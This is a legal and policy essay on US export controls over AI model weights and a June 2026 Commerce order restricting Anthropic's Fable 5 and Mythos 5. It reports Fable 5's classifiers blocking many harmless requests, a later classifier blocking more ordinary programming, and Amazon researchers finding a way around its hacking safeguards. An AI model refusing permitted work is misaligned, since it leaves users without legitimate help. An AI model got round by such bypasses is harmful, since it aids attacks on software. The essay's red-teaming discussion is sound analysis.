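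The January 2025 entry was the first American export control written for model weights. When BIS set it aside, developers faced only the general rules on dangerous end uses and embargoed destinations, and the possibility of an is-informed letter.

Careful writers disagreed about whether the entry still existed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treated it as rescinded by BIS a year earlier and concluded that Commerce had therefore probably not used it against Anthropic's models that month. Tech Policy Press described the entry as existing but not enforced, which matches what Commerce had told GAO. So in June 2026 the regulations still contained a license requirement written for closed weights, and Commerce could in principle have announced that it would enforce it.

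BIS removed the weights entry on November 19, 2026, just over 18 months after the announcement, in an interim final rule about remote access to chips. The rule's summary lists the repeal last of four measures. The agency wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept one license exception for chip manufacturing from that rule, along with its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention weights.

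### The dispute over controlling weights

Most of the public argument about the diffusion rule concerned chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in January 2025 that the government had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, objected to bureaucratic control over how American companies sold their products worldwide. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the caps on chips but keep the security standards for data centers. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in second-tier countries could get without a license.

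Think tanks also focused mostly on chips and alliances. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Barath Harithas warned that countries in the second tier might turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The arguments about weights are easier to judge separately from these.

One objection is that someone stealing a model's weights would not apply for a license. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, described 38 distinct ways an attacker might steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the servers, and a license requirement directly stops none of them. Its defenders can answer that BIS used the requirement to improve security, since a company that wanted to avoid applying for licenses had to protect its foreign data centers to a published standard. This is a good answer for exported weights, but the conditions did not apply to copies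 kept in the United States, and an attacker would presumably choose the less protected copy.

A related argument against state interference is that a company has every reason to guard a model that cost a fortune to train. That reason covers only the company's own losses. If a thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, so the developer has less reason to spend money preventing it. Economists call this an externality, and it is the usual reason for regulating safety in other industries. It supports some security requirement, though not necessarily one tied to exports.

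Foreign competition was a more damaging objection. It became much more prominent on January 20, 2025, a week after the rule took effect, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that rivaled some of the best American ones. R1 was built on an earlier model that used 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts that model's training compute at 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Critics could fairly ask why an American company should need a license to send a somewhat better model to Warsaw when anyone there could download R1.

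BIS had anticipated part of this and meant to exempt closed models that had fallen behind the best open one, so the control was supposed to protect only a lead. The disagreement is therefore about how long the lead lasts and what anyone can do with it. Keeping the weights from a rival matters a great deal if it needs three years to catch up, but if it needs only six months, the control delays it by six months at most. Defenders think even a short delay is valuable when a model can find flaws in software, because the software's owners can use the time to repair it. Critics weigh the same six months against permanent compliance costs for every developer.

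Some people who thought the chip controls were enough saw no need to control weights as well, because a rival without chips could do little with a stolen model. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and some chips get past the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the low figure is enough to serve a capable model to many users. This strengthens the case for controlling weights, but it also gives a reason to doubt how well an export agency can enforce any control.

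A version of the diplomatic objection applies to weights too. A foreign bank or ministry may refuse to send its data to an American company's servers and insist on running a model on its own machines. If American developers cannot supply a copy, it may download a Chinese one. An American company then loses a customer, and the control has not kept a capable model from anybody. Defenders would reply that most closed-weight developers refuse such requests anyway. That was broadly true in 2025, but the diffusion rule would have restricted any developer that wanted to change its policy.

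The last reading concerns precedent. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* called the controls the first ever on AI models and noted that BIS had gone ahead despite warnings from many in the technology industry. Anyone who distrusts state power over software has reason to worry about a threshold that an agency can lower without a vote in Congress. Yet a published threshold lets developers plan. For someone mainly concerned about arbitrary power, the repeal was an improvement only if nothing more discretionary replaced the rule.

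### Four readings

Seen from May 2025, the rescission could have meant several things for the state's claim over weights.

Commerce may have been surrendering that claim. It dropped the only control on weights along with the rest of the rule, expressed no regret, and did not replace the control, although it had three guidance documents ready for chips. It spoke of innovation and American dominance. The weakness of this reading is that Commerce gave up no legal power. Congress had not amended ECRA, and BIS could write a new entry at any time.

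The administration may instead have rejected this particular rule but kept the claim to control model weights. Kessler said that the government would share American AI with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", and a model's weights are clearly part of that technology. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* judged the concerns behind the rule to be as pressing as before. Steptoe also saw a change of strategy and expected aggressive use of export controls to continue. On this reading, the problem was the tiers, the paperwork or the threshold, and a better rule could fix it. Commerce promised a replacement but never indicated what it would do about weights.

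A different explanation is that officials preferred to decide case by case. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a move from broad licensing toward "tailored, risk-based controls". Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule* reported that Commerce would negotiate with countries one at a time. The guidance on training models for Chinese companies also supports this reading, since BIS warned that it might blacklist a foreign company that had broken no rule. But tailored controls need not be discretionary, because an agency can publish a narrow rule based on risk and apply it to everyone. The law firms that welcomed a more targeted approach may have hoped for that.

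The remaining possibility is that nobody was thinking much about weights. President Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement and went on to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All three countries were in the second tier and wanted chips, and during the trip the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a huge AI data center complex in Abu Dhabi. Jenner & Block suggested that new restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade talks. On this reading, the weights control was dropped only because it was in the same document as the chip caps. This fits the stated reasons well, but it is little help in predicting how officials would act once they focused on weights.

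These explanations can overlap. For instance, an administration occupied with chip deals may also like discretion. But the explanations lead to different expectations about two later events.

| If the government had... | A new published rule on weights | A model that alarms officials |
|---|---|---|
| given up its claim over weights | None | The developer decides what to do with it |
| rejected only this instrument | A replacement, with a different threshold or list of countries | Officials apply the replacement, or use older powers until it is ready |
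| chosen discretion over rules | None, or one that leaves the important terms open | An order to one company, which officials ease or lift after private talks |
| been concerned with chips and diplomacy | Only as a by-product of a rule on chips | Officials improvise, because no policy exists |

An order to a single company would rule out the reading that the government had given up control entirely, but it would fit the other three. Officials' later actions would be better evidence. If they published a standard that other developers could check their models against, the order would look like a stopgap until a better rule was ready. A private settlement with no published standard would suggest that officials either preferred discretion or had no policy, and a second case might be needed to tell which.

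## The June 2026 order that put two Anthropic models under license

Thirteen months later, the government sent an order of that kind covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. Fable 5 was the public version. Small AI systems called classifiers check its conversations for dangerous hacking requests, block any they find and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

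Some officials were uneasy about Mythos before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had started sharing Mythos in April with 12 American partners, and later added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on the Washington Post's reporting, the administration then approved a list of 111 more organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of those 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

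The government had also tested Fable 5 before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon reported the problem to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-assisted attacks posed to the financial system.

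On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic argued on the phone that the problem was minor. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that it had refused. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Herrera and Nolan's source close to the company said that nobody in government had previously told it that exporting Fable 5 was a security concern. These accounts are compatible. Anthropic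 may well have refused a request from officials, but 90 minutes is very little time to retrain and test a safeguard.

### What the letter of June 12 required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

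The order was an is-informed letter. Commerce usually names particular customers in these letters, but Lutnick named two products and required a license for every foreign customer.

He cited as his legal authority the military-intelligence provision of the export regulations and a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA section. Lawyers dispute whether either power covers a customer who only sends prompts to a model, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over the order.

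If remote use does count, the wording leads to some odd results. A French citizen with a US green card could have kept using Fable 5 in Boston, because permanent residents are not foreign persons, but a French student there on a visa could not. An American on holiday in Paris would have needed a license, since the letter covered every destination as well as every foreign person. An Indian engineer on a visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office could no longer have worked with a model they might have helped train.

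### Why Americans lost access too

Under the letter, Anthropic could still serve American citizens and permanent residents inside the United States, but it would have had to identify them first. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing country, but neither shows citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

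Commerce can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export even when the exporter did not know that it needed a license, so each misidentified user could have resulted in a violation. Business customers made users harder to identify. An American bank that used Fable 5 might employ hundreds of foreign nationals, and a software company might have built the model into a product whose users had no direct contact with Anthropic.

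Applying for licenses was also impractical. Each license would have covered only named parties, while Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. BIS would also have reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. Anthropic therefore suspended access for everyone.

This explanation is more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organizations had Mythos 5, and with a few days' notice it could probably have limited access to staff who were citizens or permanent residents. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did show American customers the disruption the order caused. But the company had only hours to decide, and it could have been prosecuted if its screening had missed anyone.

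The order may also have made the weakness harder to fix. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a license requirement covering Anthropic's foreign employees could keep some of the researchers needed for the repair away from the model.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He gave no facts to support this, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

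The fear was reasonable. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that public reports of such abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that finding to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or use. A worldwide rule makes some sense if officials expected a Russian officer to open an account through a company in Dubai. It is harder to see why the same fear called for a license for Anthropic's British or Canadian researchers.

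The reported weakness also does not explain why the order included Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to get around, and its users were organizations Anthropic had selected. The argument over the South Korean company may have mattered more in the decision to include it, but Lutnick's published reasons do not show whether it did.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen evidence of only one narrow way around the safeguards, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It disagreed that such a finding "should be cause for recalling a commercial model". It argued that no developer can currently make a model that nobody can trick, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

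On June 30 Anthropic published the results of its own tests, in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. The company had a great deal of money at stake, but more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts had also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government published no technical account that would let anyone check its claims.

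Officials could still have made a better argument than the one Anthropic answered. A small gap in the safeguards is some evidence that larger ones exist, and without safeguards, Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5. Anthropic expected somebody to find a broad bypass eventually. So testing the same request on a weaker model doesn't fully measure the risk. This would be a reason to search quickly for larger gaps, and perhaps to pause the release meanwhile, but not to demand safeguards that nobody can get around. Press accounts said officials wanted such safeguards, but many security experts say nobody knows how to build them.

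Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, and Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay earlier that month. The company wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The public evidence does not show how much Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon influenced the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. That history made it easy to suspect a grudge, especially since the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills. But Amazon's warning was real, and it came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

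### The letter of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by June 26. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to these models, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

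On that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, this time to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide that model to the organizations on an attached list, Annex A, or to their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again.

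Everyone else still needed a license, and nothing changed for Fable 5. The list's members therefore got the less guarded model while the public kept waiting for the more heavily guarded one. This makes some sense, because officials could vet a hundred known institutions but not the general public. The exemption for Anthropic's staff is harder to justify, because as worded it let the company's foreign researchers work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the same model with more protection.

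Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time". The order concerned only foreign destinations and foreign persons, so an American company that was not on the list did not legally need permission. In practice, the company still could not get Mythos 5 until Lutnick added it to the list or Anthropic found another way to satisfy the order.

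### The letter of June 30 and its terms

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access on July 1. The first of the two later letters exempted some recipients from the license requirement and the second removed it, but neither granted a license.

Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", so Anthropic could face a new order even if it kept them all.

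The company published more detailed promises on the same day:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It would tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
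- It would help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much of the list was a concession.

Anthropic had also changed Fable 5. A new classifier stopped the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. American programmers therefore got back a somewhat more restrictive product, although the order formally concerned foreigners. Lutnick's announcement of the withdrawal used a strong word for a decision that ended the company's need for export licenses. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export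 restrictions* (2026).

Fox Business could not establish which change or assurance had persuaded officials. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the precise terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed, and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the license and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. It is also unclear whether the four published promises spell out the three in the letter or go beyond them. Another developer could not have learned from the settlement what it needed to do.

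Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a proposal to score each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. The June finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. But Commerce had not agreed to act only on bypasses above a certain score.

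By September Lutnick was saying that the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he told Axios. But Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Kessler's testimony

Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's warning, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that analysis, and he said the job belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

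This does not contradict the reports about Amazon, because a call can prompt an assessment without being the basis for a decision. But the timing raises doubts about how thorough any new assessment was, since Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday afternoon. The government had tested the model before its release, but that testing had reportedly ended in approval. Anthropic later said that CAISI's researchers had examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI, which Kessler credited with judging the risk, thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the order. CAISI may have reached that view only afterwards, and strong safeguards can still leave an unacceptable risk, but Kessler did not give the committee the evaluation that would resolve the question.

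No other department reviewed the order. Kessler said none had to, because an is-informed letter does not need the formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that goes with license applications. If Anthropic had applied to provide Fable 5 to a single French bank, those departments would normally have reviewed the application, yet Commerce could require licenses for the entire world without consulting them. The four House members had asked in June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the ECRA section that Lutnick cited.

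Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy now came through private letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models and pointed to the voluntary review in the President's June executive order. He also said that developers who did not join the review now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". When a Republican member asked about the agency's policies, Kessler doubted that more regulation meant more national security. These answers and the private settlement are more consistent with a preference for discretion than with a plan to publish a replacement for the diffusion rule.

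### The order beside ECCN 4E091

Formally, both instruments let the government block transfers abroad. In practice, the order also let it block public release, although Anthropic's American staff could still legally use the models.

| Question | ECCN 4E091 | Order of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, but not remote access | Two named models, and access to them as Anthropic and Commerce applied the order |
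| Which act needs permission? | Export, reexport, transfer within a foreign country, and disclosure to some foreign persons in the United States | The same kinds of act, for every foreign person, including the developer's own staff |
| What happens if the state says nothing? | The transfer may not go ahead, unless a license exception covers it | The transfer may not go ahead without an individual license |
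| Who decides, and by what standard? | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State, by a published threshold and list of countries | The Commerce Secretary, by a finding of unacceptable risk with no published test |
| What appeal exists? | The ordinary appeal within Commerce against a refused license | The same for a refused license, but the June 30 letter offers none against a new order |

On paper, the order differs most from the January 2025 entry in controlling models and access instead of weights. Under the entry, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5's weights on its own servers and sold access worldwide without a license. The entry's exemption for permanent employees would also have let the Indian engineer in San Francisco keep working.

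The entry was broader in another way, since it applied to every developer above the threshold, but a lab could largely work out the requirements in advance. Under the 2026 order, Anthropic went from a reportedly approved release to a shutdown in three days, and other developers could not tell from the letter whether their own models would be restricted next.

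## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

The June 2026 order assumed that a company exports something when its model answers prompts from a customer abroad, even though the model stays on the server and the customer receives only text. Without that assumption, Anthropic would not need a license before a customer in Paris could use Fable 5. Commerce never publicly explained the assumption, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described as stretching export law to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

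Lutnick's wording did not settle whether remote use is an export. He required a license to export, reexport or transfer the two models, but BIS had never applied those terms to answering prompts. If answering prompts is not an export, Anthropic could have kept serving customers everywhere without breaking the order. Few companies would risk criminal penalties on that reading, and the Commerce Department evidently did not share it. In the June 26 letter, which Axios quoted, Lutnick exempted exports of Mythos 5 to listed American organizations and their foreign employees. Those organizations wanted to use the model rather than hold its weights, so the exemption makes sense only if Commerce counted use as a transfer.

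### Four things a license could cover

| Object | Example | How export law treated it before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file | A lab copies the file to a server in Abu Dhabi | ECCN 4E091 covered the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it |
| The model as "technology" | A lab lets a foreign researcher study how the whole system works | No control written for models as such |
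| The service | A user in Paris sends a prompt to a server in Virginia | Outside the regulations in general, according to BIS's published opinions |
| The outputs | A model writes out the design of a missile part | Covered if the content is controlled, though BIS had issued no guidance on AI |

A control on the weights file alone would not have affected Fable 5's ordinary users. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so only the company's foreign employees would have needed permission. To cover everyone else, Commerce had to hold that the model is an item under the export regulations, that giving someone access to it counts as releasing it, that ECRA allows interim controls on it, and that a rule about military intelligence allows a worldwide license requirement. Lawyers have had to reconstruct this argument from the powers Lutnick cited and how Commerce used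 them.

### The model as an item

The regulations define an item as a commodity, software or technology. They cover every item in the United States, so coverage is the easiest part of the government's case.

Mayer Brown nevertheless finds a gap in it. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The definition does mention "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and presumably refers to engineering models.

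Commerce could reply that the weights are information needed to use the program that runs them. It could also treat the whole model as software, but then part of its order would not hold. The deemed export rule does not cover compiled code, so if Fable 5 counted as compiled code, Anthropic could have let foreigners in the United States use it, including its own engineers.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might not have been subject to the regulations at all, because they exclude widely disseminated software. This argument seems weak for a closed-weight model. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them received a copy to pass on. Mythos 5 was not even open to the public.

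### Access as a release

The main obstacle for Commerce is three advisory opinions written by its own Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Companies can ask BIS how the regulations apply to their business, and it publishes some of the answers. It still lists these three on its *Advisory Opinions* page.

In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) considered companies that let customers run programs on rented computers over the internet. BIS decided that the export regulations do not cover this service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Providers therefore do not have to ask customers about their nationality. However, sending the customer controlled software or technical instructions is still an export. An American also needs a license to provide a service they know will directly help with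 certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even if the regulations do not cover the service.

According to Nixon Peabody (2011), BIS concluded in January 2011 that cloud companies do not need deemed export licenses for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled files. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that this covers only the customers' content. It would not have applied to a foreign researcher at Anthropic, who works with the company's own weights.

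The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerns online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. The bureau found "no export of software". It reached the same conclusion about foreign government agencies using restricted encryption software on an American server, and saw no basis for requiring a license. A prompt to Fable 5 works in much the same way, since the user sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the result.

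Commerce could reply that BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs, which the provider could not see, while Anthropic supplies the program and can read the prompts. This argument does not work for the 2014 opinion, because the program in that case also belonged to the seller.

Commerce could also argue that the 2014 opinion was wrong. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that a foreigner using Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home. If the aim is to deny a capability, the file's location hardly matters. But location matters more for an AI model than for Photoshop, because the developer can police the model's use only while the weights stay on its servers.

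Another reply is that access might amount to a release because a customer could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects this by comparing a model to compiled code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from compiled code to the source, yet the deemed export rule does not treat sharing compiled code as releasing the source. The essay also cites *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The distillation argument would apply better to a customer who had sent millions of suspicious queries than to every foreigner with an account.

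BIS can reverse an advisory opinion, but its new interpretation would still have to fit the words "export" and "release". Companies that had followed the old opinion could also fairly say they had no warning.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House passed a bill that would give Commerce the power Lutnick appeared to use. The vote on January 12, 2026, was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill, and has not passed either.

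The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the item's use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Negligent access would also count, so a provider that screened its users carelessly could be at legal risk.

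The members who spoke for the bill were thinking mostly of Chinese companies renting American chips. One of them, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text is not limited to those countries, and it does not require the foreigner to be abroad. A French student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia would be a foreign person in a different place from the item. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have had a much better basis for controlling the student's access, provided the model counted as an item.

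The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power to control remote access. The bill alone is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and another supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. It is stronger evidence when combined with the BIS opinions, because together they suggest that the agency and the House understood the law in the same way.

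### Interim controls without the usual process

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA as the source of his power over emerging technology. That section allows Commerce to impose interim controls by sending an individual exporter a letter saying that it needs a license, without first publishing a regulation.

The difficulty is that the section covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", in the wording that LegalFix reproduces. That subsection sets up a process in which several departments must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public comment period, as the text at FindLaw shows.

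The four House members asked about this process in their letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), but cited the wrong paragraph, (b)(2), which concerns how strict a control should be. Their point holds under subsection (a). They also asked whether Commerce would follow the process if it applied the control to other developers.

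Commerce could sensibly argue, as a matter of policy, that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if the public had to comment first. But "interim controls" can also naturally mean controls for the months between identifying a technology and finishing the regulation, which would leave the process intact. The government could add that BIS asked for public comments on possible emerging technologies in November 2018 and included AI on the list. But BIS was then asking how to define the category and did not identify any model.

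ECRA's exemption from ordinary administrative procedure probably doesn't make the order valid either. It exempts BIS from the general rulemaking statute, but ECRA itself requires this comment period. The exemption does make the requirement harder for a company to enforce in court.

### A worldwide ban based on listed countries

Lutnick's other authority, the military-intelligence provision in section 744.22(b) of the regulations, does not depend on the emerging-technology process. It applies to specific transactions that risk diversion to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. If the order has a sound legal basis, it is more likely to be this provision.

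The provision concerns a handful of countries, and France and Canada are not among them. Commerce's best argument for applying it there anyway is that it covers diversion as well as direct sales, and that Anthropic could not reliably tell who was behind an account in Paris or Toronto. But if that is enough, the provision allows a license requirement for any product with anonymous customers, and the word "specific" no longer limits its scope.

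The House members asked for the factual basis of the risk finding and the technical evaluations behind it. Those facts matter to the legal argument because a worldwide ban is easier to defend if Anthropic's safeguards had largely failed than if a tester had found one minor gap. The June 26 exemption makes the reasoning harder to follow because, as Axios quoted it, it covered the listed organizations' foreign employees without distinguishing between nationalities, although Lutnick had based the order on a danger from particular countries.

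### Controlling what a model writes

Commerce could avoid the question of whether remote use releases the model by regulating its outputs, which the user plainly receives. The regulations define technology by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model produced it. Since 2022 the control list has included some technology for developing intrusion software, with exclusions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Working exploit code from Mythos 5 might come close to that category.

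Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four American developers. The researchers asked plain questions without trying to get around safeguards. In at least one category of weapon, each model produced information that the State Department's separate rules on arms exports probably cover. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, and it kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't judge how much the information would have helped anyone.

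The exemption for published information would not cover every answer a model gives. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication.

The article argues that the developer of a closed-weight model is the exporter of such an answer. Civil penalties do not require fault, so the developer could be liable even if a user got the answer with a deceptive prompt. The article's argument is in tension with the 2009 opinion, in which BIS said that a cloud provider does not export the data its customers generate. But those customers supplied their own programs, whereas an AI developer supplies the program that produces the technical content. BIS has not said whether that difference matters.

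Even under this theory, the June order was too broad, because a French novelist who asks Fable 5 for help with a plot receives no controlled technology. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce would have to justify the ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, however, Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not specify any outputs.

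A rule limited to dangerous outputs would be easier to defend in court but very hard to follow. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden for a Russian in Russia, and a chatbot seldom has enough information to distinguish the two. It can also take an expert hours to classify a single document.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind American sanctions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to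 seek an injunction.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Legion then dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, so no judge decided in that case whether remote access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped the case in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The withdrawal would have threatened the case even if Legion had continued, because courts do not decide disputes that no longer exist. In an unpublished order, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department agreed to stop refusing its license applications, and vacated the lower court's judgment.

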